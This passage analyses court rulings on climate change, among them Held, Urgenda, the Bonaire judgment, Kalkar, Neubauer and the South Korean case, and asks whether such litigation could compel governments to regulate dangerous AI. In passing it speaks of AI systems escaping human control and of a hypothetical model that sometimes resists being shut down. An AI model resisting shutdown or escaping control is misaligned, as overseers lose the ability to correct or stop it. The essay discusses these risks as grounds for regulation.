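Rikki Held, one of the *Lighthiser* claimants, had already won a climate case in a state court. She and 15 other young people sued Montana in 2020. Unlike the federal constitution, Montana's gives everyone a right to a "clean and healthful environment" and says the state "shall maintain and improve" it for present and future generations.

The claimants challenged a statute that barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines. A judge struck it down in 2023 after a trial. In *Held v. State of Montana* (2024), the Montana Supreme Court affirmed that decision by six votes to one and ruled that the right includes a stable climate. The court rejected the argument that Montana's emissions were too small to matter.

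The right is also preventive. In a 1999 water pollution case, the same court said that Montanans can invoke it before "dead fish float on the surface" of their rivers. A claimant with such a right does not have to prove that a catastrophe has begun.

Still, *Held* produced a much smaller order than the *Juliana* claimants had wanted. The young Montanans had also asked for a plan to reduce the state's emissions, but the trial judge dismissed that request in 2021 because it would have required her to make policy. The final judgment removed a ban on considering emissions, but it did not limit emissions or require agencies to refuse any permit.

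So the text of Montana's constitution gave the judges a duty to enforce, but it did not remove the difficulty over remedies that ended *Juliana*. Someone suing for AI regulation would lack even such a text, because no state or federal constitution appears to contain a right to protection from dangerous AI. California's lists "pursuing and obtaining safety" among people's inalienable rights, but this is much vaguer than a command that the state "shall maintain" something. A right to a healthy environment might cover a data centre's use of water, or a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help and released, but applying it to an AI system that escaped human control would be a stretch.

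If a state adopted a constitutional right to protection from dangerous AI, *Held* suggests that a court might strike down a statute that barred regulators from considering the risk of an AI system escaping control when they decide whether to let it run a power station. The court would be much less likely to order a comprehensive plan for AI safety. Montana has so far legislated mainly in the opposite direction. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows the state to restrict the lawful private use of computing power only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

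## Urgenda: an order to reach a target by a date

In June 2015, two months before the young Americans filed *Juliana*, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The claimant was Urgenda, a foundation that campaigns for a faster move to a sustainable economy. It had first written to the government in November 2012 and sued a year later, according to Linklaters' *Climate Litigation*. It wanted a cut of 40% by 2020, or at least 25%.

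In a case brought by Urgenda, the District Court ordered the Dutch government on 24 June 2015 to limit annual Dutch emissions, "or cause them to be limited", so that they were at least 25% below the 1990 level at the end of 2020. The Court of Appeal upheld the order on 9 October 2018, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) did so on 20 December 2019. The judges didn't specify how to meet the target, so the government could close coal plants, tax petrol or pay farmers to keep fewer cows. Judge Hurwitz thought an American court had no power to order a government to achieve a result in this way.

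### From negligence to human rights

The District Court based the order on negligence. It drew on a 1965 case in which a drinks deliveryman left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café and a customer fell in. Dutch judges decide such cases by asking how likely an accident was, how serious it could be and how much trouble it would have been to prevent. The District Court asked similar questions about climate change and concluded that the government had breached its duty of care.

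Urgenda had also invoked Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that now binds 46 states. Article 2 protects life, and Article 8 protects private and family life. The District Court held that Urgenda could not rely on these articles directly, because only a victim can complain to the European Court of Human Rights and Urgenda, as a foundation, was not a victim.

The Court of Appeal disagreed. The victim requirement governs access to the European Court in Strasbourg, while Dutch law decides who may sue in the Netherlands. The Dutch civil code lets an organisation sue for the people whose interests it represents, so Urgenda could rely on the rights of everyone living in the country. The Court of Appeal upheld the order under Articles 2 and 8, and the Supreme Court agreed.

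The new legal basis made the order easier to defend. Dutch courts may not test an Act of Parliament against the constitution, but the constitution requires them to apply binding human rights treaties, even over a conflicting statute. When the government objected that judges were making policy, the Supreme Court could answer that it was applying a treaty the country had accepted. The Convention also requires national courts to provide an effective remedy. The reasoning became useful abroad too, because claimants in other European countries can invoke Articles 2 and 8 but not Dutch negligence law.

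### How the courts arrived at 25%

The 25% figure comes from governments' agreement that the world should warm by no more than 2 °C. Scientists estimated that warming was reasonably likely to stay within this limit if the atmosphere held no more than 450 parts per million of greenhouse gases in 2100. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) compared ways of staying below that concentration and found that developed countries would have to emit 25 to 40% less in 2020 than in 1990, and 80 to 95% less in 2050.

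This range was not binding. But when the European Court interprets the Convention, it looks for "common ground" among states, which it may find in non-binding documents. The Supreme Court found a great deal of common ground here. Successive climate conferences, from Bali in 2007 to Paris in 2015, had endorsed the need for a reduction of this size, and EU institutions had said that 30% was necessary.

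The government's own record also counted against it. Until 2011 the Netherlands had aimed to cut emissions by 30% by 2020, and in 2009 a minister had told parliament that developed countries needed to cut 25 to 40% to stay on a credible path to the 2 °C goal. The government then switched to an EU-wide target of 20% and never gave a scientific reason. It promised to catch up later, with cuts of 49% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. When the Court of Appeal asked what 2020 figure would lie on the same line as those later targets, the government answered 28%.

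The government argued that newer IPCC scenarios, published in 2013 and 2014, allowed more time for the cuts. But 87% of the scenarios that met the goal assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the air, and no technology could do this on the necessary scale. The Supreme Court considered it irresponsible to base policy on those scenarios. The government also said that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The judges replied that the Netherlands was richer than most of the group and had very high emissions per person, and that the government had not explained why it should do less.

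The courts chose the bottom of the range to leave the government as much freedom as possible. The Supreme Court added that judges may set such a minimum only in "clear-cut cases". The gap between the order and existing policy was small by 2018, when forecasters expected a cut of about 23%, with a margin from 19 to 27%.

The judges used a figure that scientists had derived and governments had repeatedly endorsed, rather than calculating a safe level of emissions themselves. They then required the government to justify doing less. The government might have won if it had produced a credible study showing how it could delay cuts and still reach its 2050 target.

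### A danger that was uncertain and decades away

The government argued that the danger was too general for Articles 2 and 8. Under the European Court's case law, a state must act against a "real and immediate risk" that it knows about, but the worst effects of climate change were decades away and would not be limited to particular people.

The Supreme Court answered that "immediate" means that a risk directly threatens people, not that it will happen soon. It cited a Turkish case in which the European Court had applied Article 8 to pollution that might not occur for twenty to fifty years. The Supreme Court also accepted that the danger could threaten the whole population. In the American cases on dangers created by the state, by contrast, a threat to everyone is too unspecific to support a claim.

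The Supreme Court held that states must take preventive measures even if it is uncertain whether the danger will materialise, as long as there is a "sufficiently genuine possibility" that it will. The judges cited the precautionary principle and gave it mandatory effect, though they used it to interpret the Convention rather than as a separate source of duties.

The Court of Appeal had also applied the precautionary principle to the remedy. Nobody could be certain that a 25% cut would help keep warming below 2 °C, but the court found it enough that this was highly plausible. It treated the forecast's margin of error as a reason to order the government to do more, because a real chance of missing 25% was unacceptable when the danger was so great.

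Urgenda offers less support for a case about AI than it first appears to, because the Dutch courts never had to decide whether the danger was real. The government accepted the findings of climate science, agreed that emissions had to fall and disputed only the pace and the legal duty. A government defending its AI policy would probably call experts who consider a loss of control implausible. The judges would then have to resolve that disagreement before they could find that a loss of control was a genuine possibility.

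### A small share of a global problem

The Netherlands produced about 0.5% of the world's emissions, and the government said that a slightly larger Dutch cut would have no measurable effect on the temperature. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because every country could use it, which would leave no country accountable. It compared emissions to pollutants that several states discharge into the same river, where each state is responsible for its own discharge. The Netherlands therefore had to do "its part", whatever other countries did.

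The judges also argued from physics that "no reduction is negligible." The world can emit only a limited amount more before it exceeds a given temperature, and each tonne a country avoids emitting leaves more of that budget. This reasoning is physically sound, but an American court might not accept it as proof of redressability.

The legal half of this reasoning applies to AI better than the physical half. If several countries host developers that could cause a catastrophe, each country can reasonably be held responsible for those on its own territory. But the danger does not add up across countries the way emissions do. If the Netherlands prevented a company in Eindhoven from building a dangerous model and a company elsewhere built the same model six months later, Dutch residents might be no safer. The benefit of the Dutch restriction would depend on how people used the six-month delay.

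### *Waterpakt* and the order to legislate

The government's last defence was that the court had in effect ordered it to pass laws. In *Waterpakt* (2003), environmental groups had asked the courts to order the state to pass legislation complying with an EU directive on nitrate pollution from farms. The Supreme Court had refused, even though the directive's deadline had passed, reasoning that whether to enact a law was a political decision and that a law would bind people who were not part of the lawsuit.

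In *Urgenda* the Supreme Court interpreted this rule narrowly. A court may not order "legislation with a particular, specific content", but it may declare that the absence of a law is unlawful and order the state to take measures that achieve a certain goal. The Supreme Court relied on a 2010 case about a Calvinist party that did not let women stand for election. In that case it had held that the state must take effective action against the exclusion, but that a court could not prescribe which action.

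The government replied that many of the possible measures would require legislation. The Supreme Court accepted this but thought it made no difference, because parliament would still decide what the laws contained. The Court of Appeal had also said that the government had not shown that legislation was the only way to comply.

Later events partly support the critics. Few measures could reduce emissions enough in the little time left, and burning less coal was the obvious one. In December 2019 parliament passed a law banning the use of coal to generate electricity. The law closed one plant in Amsterdam almost at once and gave the others between five and ten years. Vattenfall, which owned the Amsterdam plant, had not been a party to Urgenda's lawsuit and was the kind of outsider that the rule in *Waterpakt* protects. The state did pay it €52.5 million in compensation.

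The distinction between ordering a law and ordering a result is clearest when the government can reach the result in many ways. It is less clear when the deadline is close or when only one or two measures would work. For example, an order that no untested frontier model may be on the Dutch market by 2029 would be close to an order for a particular law, because the government could hardly comply without prohibiting the sale of untested models.

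If parliament had rejected every proposal for reducing emissions, the state would have breached the order, but no judge could have enacted the missing law. The order also carried no financial penalty, so compliance depended on Dutch governments being willing to obey their courts.

### The emissions figure for 2020

The Netherlands narrowly met the target. Its emissions in 2020 were 25.5% below the 1990 level, according to *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022) by Statistics Netherlands (CBS). This was the agency's third estimate. Its first, in March 2021, was 24.5%, which would have been a breach, as the agency's *Urgenda target* (2022) explains. A government can therefore be unsure whether it has obeyed an order even when the order concerns something as well defined as tonnes of greenhouse gas.

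Accounts differ on how much the pandemic helped the Netherlands meet its 2020 target. NL Times' *Dutch greenhouse gas emissions down 9% in 2022 achieving court ordered target* (2023) attributes the result mostly to the pandemic, while DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands reaches climate target, but luck played a major role* (2022) calls the pandemic's effect limited and points to coal and warm weather. Enerdata's *Netherlands met its 2020 GHG emission reduction target* gives figures that largely reconcile the two. Emissions fell by 16 million tonnes in 2020. Power companies burned less coal, which cut electricity emissions by 9 million tonnes, and people stayed at home, which cut transport emissions by 4.5 million.

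Coal therefore mattered more overall, but the country finished only a little over one million tonnes below the permitted maximum of 165.4 million. It would have missed the target if transport emissions had fallen by a third less than they did. In April 2020 the Dutch environmental assessment agency already expected the government to succeed only because of the mild winter and the pandemic, as NL Times' *Gov't ready to slash CO2 emissions; Activists criticize nitrogen plan* (2020) reported. Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, agreed that the result was a coincidence and "not because of policy" (NL Times' *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say*).

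Minnesma's verdict is a little harsh, since emissions from coal plants fell by 80% between 2015 and 2020, partly because some of them closed. But the order did not keep emissions down to the required level. In 2021 they rose again to only 23.9% below the 1990 level by the first estimate, according to *Greenhouse gas emissions 2.1 percent higher in 2021* (2022), also from the statistics agency. The agency applies the 25% target to every year from 2020 onwards, although the order's only stated deadline is the end of 2020. No sanction appears to have followed.

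By 2025 the reduction had reached 36%, but emissions rose by 0.8% that year, according to *Increase in greenhouse gas emissions in 2025* (Statistics Netherlands (CBS), 2026). The Dutch Climate Act aims for a 55% reduction by 2030.

### The Bonaire judgment

On 28 January 2026, the District Court in The Hague made a different type of order. Greenpeace had sued on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a low-lying Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. Greenpeace wanted the Netherlands to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 and make a plan to protect the island (The Straits Times, *Netherlands 'insufficiently' protects Caribbean island from climate change, court rules*). Eight residents had also sued, but the court ruled in 2024 that Greenpeace already represented their interests (Climate Case Chart, *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v. The Netherlands*).

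The court found that the government had violated the islanders' right to private and family life and had discriminated against them by preparing the European part of the country sooner and more systematically. It was the first Dutch court to apply *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court's 2024 climate judgment, according to Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026).

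The court gave the government 18 months to put economy-wide emission targets into national legislation, with interim targets up to 2050. The government must also draw up an adaptation plan that includes Bonaire and carry it out by 2030. Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) points out that the court prescribed no figures.

In *Urgenda* the courts set the emissions target and let the government choose whether to legislate, whereas the Bonaire court required legislation and left the target largely to the government. This gives the government more discretion over the target but is harder to reconcile with *Waterpakt*, since the government can't comply without changing the law. However, the court did not dictate the "particular, specific content" that the Supreme Court had ruled out. A higher court could reasonably decide either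 way on whether the order is compatible with *Waterpakt*.

The government appealed in April and asked for the judgment to be suspended in the meantime. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Hof laat Greenpeace de Klimaatwet dicteren*, an opinion piece hostile to Greenpeace, quotes the government's lawyer as calling the judgment an impermissible order to legislate. The lawyer also argued that changing a law usually takes 18 to 30 months. If parliament met the deadline, the law would probably be in place before the appeal was over, and repealing it would require another law.

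On 24 November 2026 the Court of Appeal largely refused to suspend the Bonaire climate ruling, so the targets must be in law by 28 July 2027 (Gore-Langton (2026), *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*). The judges exempted only international aviation and shipping, because Greenpeace had never asked for targets on these (Nieuws.nl's *Hof*). In July the broadcaster NOS had found that the government was not taking measures to meet its obligations to the island (Quell (2026), *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling*). On 4 December ministers informed parliament about the next steps in the appeal (1848.nl's *Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026)). The Court of Appeal has yet to rule on the judgment itself.

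### What could replace the 25% in an AI case

Suppose a Dutch foundation invokes Articles 2 and 8 to ask the same courts to protect residents from AI systems that escape human control, and the judges accept that the danger is real. They then need a minimum that the government must achieve.

An expert body would have to supply the target for AI. The nearest equivalent to the IPCC is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about thirty countries. It summarises the research and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI, and told it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The IPCC does not prescribe policy either, but governments had given it a temperature limit, and it had models that connected temperature to emissions. Governments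 have not agreed on an acceptable level of danger from AI, and no accepted model connects a given rule to a given reduction in that danger.

A limit on computing power is the most obvious number for a court to order, because the court could check it, but the thresholds in existing and proposed laws are not limits. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and the proposed FRONTIER Act sets one at 10^26. Legislators chose these figures to decide which models deserve closer attention. Developers may lawfully exceed them, and by Epoch AI's count more than 30 models had passed 10^25 by mid-2025. A claimant could call the EU figure common ground, since the Netherlands and 26 other countries apply it, but a judge who turned it into a maximum would be imposing a prohibition that no legislature had adopted.

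The number would also go out of date. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 has much the same effect on the climate as one emitted in 1990. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could build an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and a limit of 10^26 would then permit models that had once required eight times as much.

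A duty to test models before release has more agreement behind it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to assess their models for severe risks and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. The Netherlands was among the governments that agreed there to work towards shared thresholds. This resembles the climate conferences, except that the governments did not agree on what the thresholds should be. A court could order that every frontier model be tested, but it would have no agreed list of tests or pass mark. A developer could comply by testing a model and still release it after finding that it sometimes resists being shut down.

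EU law is another obstacle to a Dutch order on testing. The EU treaties let member states adopt stricter environmental rules than the EU's own, and the Supreme Court relied on this when it held the Netherlands to more than the EU target. The AI Act, by contrast, is an internal market law and generally prevents member states from adding restrictions. A Dutch court could perhaps order the government to argue for stricter rules in Brussels, but not to get them adopted.

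The third candidate is a maximum probability of losing control. Dutch law already sets a limit of this type for floods: by 2050, nobody behind a dike should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in one. That standard works because engineers can use water levels, soil samples and past floods to estimate how likely a dike is to fail. With AI, the estimates are opinions. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%, while the mean answer was considerably higher. A claimant could propose the 1 in 100,000 limit for AI, and a judge might find it reasonable, but nobody could show whether the government had met it.

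The claimant might do better with the government's own past statements, which were central to the ruling in *Urgenda*. In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, and it has not introduced a general law since winning office. This slightly resembles the Dutch retreat from 30% to 20%, but the Dutch target was official policy, rested on published science and included a number. A court that held British ministers to the manifesto would still have to decide what the regulation should require.

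An order modelled on the Bonaire judgment would avoid some of this difficulty. The court could give the government 18 months to choose a limit on the danger from frontier AI and put it into law, so the judges would not need to know the right number. They would still need a reason to find the present law inadequate. In the Bonaire case, the court found that Dutch legislation fell short of minimum standards agreed at the United Nations. States have not agreed on any such minimum for AI, so a court ruling on AI would have to derive the government's duty to set a limit from the Convention alone.

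## Germany and South Korea: constitutional courts that set deadlines for the legislature

Constitutional courts in Germany and South Korea have the job of reviewing Acts of parliament, and if they find an Act inadequate, they can set a date by which parliament must replace it. They therefore have less to explain than the Dutch Supreme Court did in *Urgenda*, where it had to say why ordering a result was different from ordering a law. The German and South Korean courts have both set such deadlines over climate change, although the German court had earlier refused to overrule parliament's judgement about an uncertain danger.

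### The reactor at Kalkar

The earlier German case concerned a fast-breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The authorities issued a first construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have it revoked. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only by taking every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology".

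In *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1977), the higher administrative court in Münster (OVG Muenster) found that the licensing provision violated the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy as far as it covered fast breeder reactors. These reactors run on plutonium, and the court thought parliament itself should decide whether to allow such a dangerous technology. The court used the separation of powers to make parliament regulate, although governments usually invoke it to keep judges out of regulation.

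The question then went to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the judges agreed that only parliament could decide whether to permit nuclear power, but held that it had done so by passing the Act. They also pointed out that the reactor was a prototype. Parliament would not have to decide about commercial breeders until the 1990s at the earliest.

The Münster judges had also feared that a large breeder industry would endanger people's freedom. The Constitutional Court replied that no one could yet know whether the technology would be useful or harmful. Given this uncertainty, it said, parliament and the government bore the political responsibility, and courts should not substitute their own assessment "because legal criteria for such decisions do not exist". The court saw little point in hearing evidence, since the answer depended mostly on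 future political developments. It showed similar restraint decades later, when a complainant feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth.

This reasoning would have applied even if the judges had been physicists, because they would still have had no legal rule for deciding how much danger from plutonium Germany should accept in return for cheap electricity.

The court did attach duties to parliament's freedom. Every branch of the state had to try to recognise dangers in time, and parliament might have to re-examine a decision if new developments undermined it. If the feared dangers became probable, parliament would have to act. But the court left it to the "responsible political organs" to assess that probability, so the duty is of little use to a claimant who thinks parliament has misjudged the danger.

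### Residual risk

The Act allowed officials to license a reactor even if nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. The Constitutional Court accepted this remaining chance of an accident, called the residual risk, because requiring absolute certainty would prohibit almost every technology. It reasoned that once the best available science had excluded an accident for all practical purposes, the remaining risk was due to the limits of human knowledge, and everyone had to bear it as part of living in society. Rybski writes that the concept of residual risk is controversial but that the court has applied it consistently.

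Residual risk is only the risk that remains after the best possible precautions, so it does not excuse a government that has done nothing. The court also required accidents with worse consequences to be less likely. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable for a leak that closes a road, but not for one that makes a city uninhabitable.

Both requirements came from the Atomic Energy Act, so a court could apply them to AI only if a statute demanded equally strict precautions. Even then, the residual risk would be hard to estimate. Engineers can list the ways a cooling system might fail and add a second pump, but researchers don't know all the ways a future AI system might escape human control, so they cannot say how much of the danger a given precaution removes.

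The Act's wording is still a useful model for AI legislation. Parliament referred to current scientific knowledge instead of fixing safety limits in the statute, and left officials and judges to apply that standard. The Constitutional Court approved, because rigid limits would have gone out of date and made people less safe. It called the open wording a dynamic protection of fundamental rights.

Politicians eventually stopped the project. Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the final permits, and the federal government abandoned it in 1991.

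### The duty to protect in German law

Article 2(2) of the German constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees the right to life and physical integrity. Since its first abortion judgment in 1975, the Constitutional Court has interpreted this right as giving the state a duty to protect people, as well as limiting what the state itself may do. The duty applies before any harm occurs, whoever causes the danger.

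A court can enforce a limit on the state more easily than a duty to protect. If police are beating a prisoner, the court can tell them to stop. If a factory might explode, parliament could close it, move it, inspect it or evacuate the neighbours, and the right to life does not determine which. The Constitutional Court therefore leaves parliament a wide choice. It finds a breach only in the following situations:

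- The state has taken no precautionary measures at all.
- Its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the required level of protection.
- Its measures fall significantly short of that level.

Claimants seldom meet this test. In 1987, for example, the court rejected complaints from people who lived near depots for American chemical weapons.

But in December 2021 the court did find a breach. Nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses feared that doctors would refuse them intensive care if the pandemic filled the hospitals, and Germany had no statute on how to choose between patients. The court found that parliament had failed to protect disabled people from discrimination and told it to act without delay. None of the claimants had yet been refused a bed, so this was an order for preventive legislation. The court let parliament choose the safeguards, such as criteria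 for doctors or a rule that several doctors must decide together.

The claimants in that case had two advantages that people seeking AI regulation would probably lack. Parliament had done nothing, which is the easiest breach to prove, and the constitution expressly forbids disability discrimination. Parliament passed a law in 2022, but the court annulled it in 2025 after doctors challenged it, because the power to regulate the matter belonged to the states.

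### Why Germany had not breached its duty in *Neubauer*

In 2019 the German parliament passed a Climate Change Act. It required emissions in 2030 to be at least 55% below their 1990 level and set yearly limits up to 2030 for sectors such as transport. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to set declining limits in 2025. Young Germans, including the activist Luisa Neubauer, and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal complained to the Constitutional Court that this was too little.

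In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), usually called *Neubauer*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court unanimously held that the state's duty to protect covers climate change. The duty applied even though Germany produced about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and could not stop global warming alone.

The court then found no breach. Germany had clearly taken measures, and the Act aimed for climate neutrality by 2050 and required emissions to keep falling. The measures would have been manifestly unsuitable if Germany had not aimed for climate neutrality, and completely inadequate if it had let climate change continue and only adapted to the heat.

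The claimants' best argument was that the measures fell significantly short. They wanted Germany to aim for at most 1.5 °C of warming, whereas the Act adopted the Paris Agreement's goal of well below 2 °C and preferably 1.5 °C. The judges thought the science was too uncertain for the constitution to require the stricter limit. They added that adaptation could also protect people's health, for example by planting more trees in cities or leaving land beside rivers open. Studies predicted that existing policies would reduce emissions by only 51 or 52% by 2030, but the government still had time to correct this.

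Uncertainty therefore helped the government, much as it had in *Kalkar*. If the claimants had relied only on the duty to protect, they would have lost.

### The argument from freedom after 2030

The young Germans won because the Act would restrict their freedom. The argument begins with Article 20a of the Basic Law, which requires the state to protect the "natural foundations of life" for future generations. The court held that this includes a duty to limit global warming and that parliament had defined the limit by adopting the Paris goal. Judges could therefore enforce that limit without choosing it themselves.

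A temperature limit leaves the world a limited carbon budget, as the Dutch judges had also reasoned. An expert council that advises the German government had calculated Germany's share. It took the world's remaining budget for a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.75 °C and gave Germany 1.1% of it, matching its share of the world's population. This left Germany 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards.

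The Act allowed Germany to emit a little over 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030. That would leave less than 1 billion tonnes in the country's carbon budget, barely enough for another year. After that, the constitution would require the state to restrict almost everything that still caused emissions, including driving, heating and much of industry. Someone who was 15 in 2021 would face those restrictions at 25.

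The judges concluded that the Act already affected future freedom, because every tonne emitted now reduces what people may emit later. They called this an "advance interference-like effect". The state must justify any interference with freedom as proportionate, and one generation may not use up most of the budget and leave the next to make drastic cuts. The judges held that the Act violated the claimants' rights because it lacked adequate rules for the years after 2030, but they did not find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional.

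Under the Constitution, parliament had to plan the later cuts early enough for people to prepare. If a car manufacturer knows in 2022 that transport will have only a small emissions allowance in 2035, it can develop electric cars, and people can keep travelling when the allowance shrinks. If the manufacturer learns this only in 2034, the state may have to ban journeys to stay within the allowance.

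The judges also objected that the Act left the later limits to the government. Parliament had to set them itself or at least give the government detailed criteria. In *Kalkar* the court had praised open wording because it let officials keep up with science. It now explained that this reasoning did not apply, because the problem was that companies needed rules in advance to develop the technology at all, not that rules might fall behind it.

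### Article 20a and the special duty of care

The carbon budget was a rough estimate. The IPCC calculated that the world could emit 420 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2018 and still have a two-thirds chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower this figure by up to 400 billion tonnes. The government argued that nobody could draw conclusions from such figures.

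The Constitutional Court disagreed, pointing out that the true budget could be smaller as well as larger. It held that Article 20a places a "special duty of care" on parliament when the science of an environmental danger is uncertain. Parliament must then consider even indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible, if they are "sufficiently reliable". The IPCC's estimates met this condition because scientists had reviewed them in a careful and open process.

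This gives the precautionary principle limited mandatory force in German constitutional law. Parliament must take the indications into account but need not adopt any particular measure. The court found that the 2030 target satisfied this duty because Germany would nearly exhaust the estimated budget by then but not exceed it.

The uncertainty mattered more in the argument about freedom. Nobody could show that the restrictions after 2030 would be unbearable, but there was a significant risk that they would be, and the judges held that parliament had to reduce it. They cited *Kalkar* for the principle that a law that accepts a serious risk to fundamental rights may have to minimize that risk.

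### The amended German targets

In a decision published on 29 April 2021, the court gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to regulate the period after 2030 and left the existing provisions in force. The government approved a bill within two weeks. By the end of June, parliament had raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65%, added an 88% target for 2040 and moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

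This went well beyond the order. The court had not required a stricter target for 2030 and, unlike the Dutch courts, had not chosen a figure itself. But a federal election was due that September, and no major party wanted to be seen delaying.

Parliament loosened the Act in 2024, so a sector such as transport may now exceed its yearly limit if other sectors make up for it. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Luisa Neubauer, have brought a new case arguing that German policy no longer meets the standard the court set in 2021.

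### South Korea's missing targets

The first South Korean complainants were teenagers who went to court in March 2020. Other groups filed complaints later, and one of the complainants had not yet been born. The Carbon Neutrality Act required emissions to fall by at least 35% between 2018 and 2030, and the government had set the target at 40%. The Act aimed for carbon neutrality in 2050 but set no emissions targets for the years between 2030 and 2050.

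The Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) decided the case on 29 August. South Korea's constitution gives everyone a right to a "healthy and pleasant environment" and requires the state to try to prevent disasters. As in Germany, the judges leave the choice of measures to the elected branches. They ask only whether the state has taken at least the minimum measures that are appropriate and effective. They assess this using scientific facts and international standards.

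The judges upheld the target of a 40% cut in emissions by 2030. The complainants had divided the world's remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C by population and calculated that South Korea would use up its share by about 2025. The court replied that there was no agreed method for dividing the budget. Governments had recognised that global emissions needed to fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030, but the judges would not derive a figure for one country from this. They also noted that the target was slightly stricter than cutting emissions by the same amount every year from 2018 to 2050, which would produce a reduction of 37.5% by 2030.

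All the judges did, however, find a violation in the gap in targets from 2031 to 2049, as Asia Business Daily's *All Judges Unanimously Declare "Article 8, Paragraph 1 of the Carbon Neutrality* reports. The Act required the government to review its targets every five years. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the court objected that leaving later targets to the government's discretion could not guarantee a steady reduction and would shift the burden to future generations. The judges also thought such an important decision needed a public debate in parliament.

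The two courts reached similar results through different reasoning. The German judges found no breach of the duty to protect and relied instead on future freedom, while the Korean judges made the burden on future generations part of the test for adequate protection. A claimant seeking AI regulation might prefer the Korean approach because it does not require proof that current law already interferes with freedom.

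### The missed deadline

The Korean court gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026. Its climate committee did not start a public consultation until 3 February, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘2월→5월→?’···탄소중립기본법 개정, 언제까지 미뤄지나*. A panel of 300 citizens, with 40 representatives of future generations, recommended making larger emissions cuts early. The committee still could not agree and dissolved on 29 May. An activist from the group Plan 1.5 accepted that the country's political crisis had pushed climate policy aside, but said party leaders showed little interest afterwards either. The climate minister blamed disagreement between the parties and between ministries.

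Parliament passed the amendment on 26 August, about six months late. Segye Ilbo's *‘2040년 NDC 69~80%’ 탄소중립기본법, 국회 본회의 통과* reports that it requires emissions to fall from 2018 levels by 69 to 80% by 2040 and by 84 to 90% by 2045. The president will choose the exact figures by decree, for 2040 by June 2031 and for 2045 by June 2036. The lower end of each range assumes equal cuts every year, and the upper end assumes faster cuts at the start. Emissions trading and other regulation must follow the lower end.

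Critics think that this defies the court. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *기후특위, 2040년 69~80%·2045년 84~90% 온실가스 감축 목표 합의* reports that 77.9% of the citizens in the consultation wanted larger cuts early to avoid burdening the future, and that one environmental researcher expects the lower figures to become the real targets. Parliament can reasonably reply that the court accepted the same arrangement for 2030, with a minimum set by law and the exact figure set by decree. The critics can answer that the judges wanted a stricter review of the later period because South Korea's emissions had peaked so late.

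The deadline was also a poor threat, because missing it could hurt the complainants. When the Korean court finds a law unconstitutional but keeps it in force until a certain date, the law normally lapses if parliament hasn't replaced it by then. This helps claimants who object to a prohibition. In 2019, for example, the court set a deadline for replacing the country's abortion ban, parliament missed it, and the ban lapsed at the start of 2021. But the climate complainants wanted more regulation. A lapse in March 2026 would remove the legal minimum for 2030 and give them nothing for later years. A court that finds an AI safety law too weak should therefore do what the German judges did and keep the old provision in force until parliament replaces it.

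### A version of the argument for AI

A German claimant who relied only on the state's duty to protect people from AI would probably lose. The EU's AI Act already regulates the most capable models, so a court could not find that no protective measures exist. To show that the existing measures fall significantly short, the claimant would need an agreed level of protection to compare them with. South Korea also has an AI statute, in force since January 2026, which requires developers of very large models to manage the risks those models pose.

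The argument from future freedom looks more promising because the German claimants won with it even though the state's safeguards were adequate for the time being. A claimant seeking AI regulation would argue that allowing too much now will force parliament to impose harsh restrictions later.

Suppose training a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon costs €400 million. Only a few companies can afford this, and the state can inspect them all. If the computing power required halved every eight months, training the same model would cost about €800,000 six years later, even if computer chips got no cheaper. Thousands of companies and universities could then afford it. The state might have to monitor everyone with enough chips or forbid them to own the chips. Students and small businesses would lose freedoms because of a danger they had done nothing to create.

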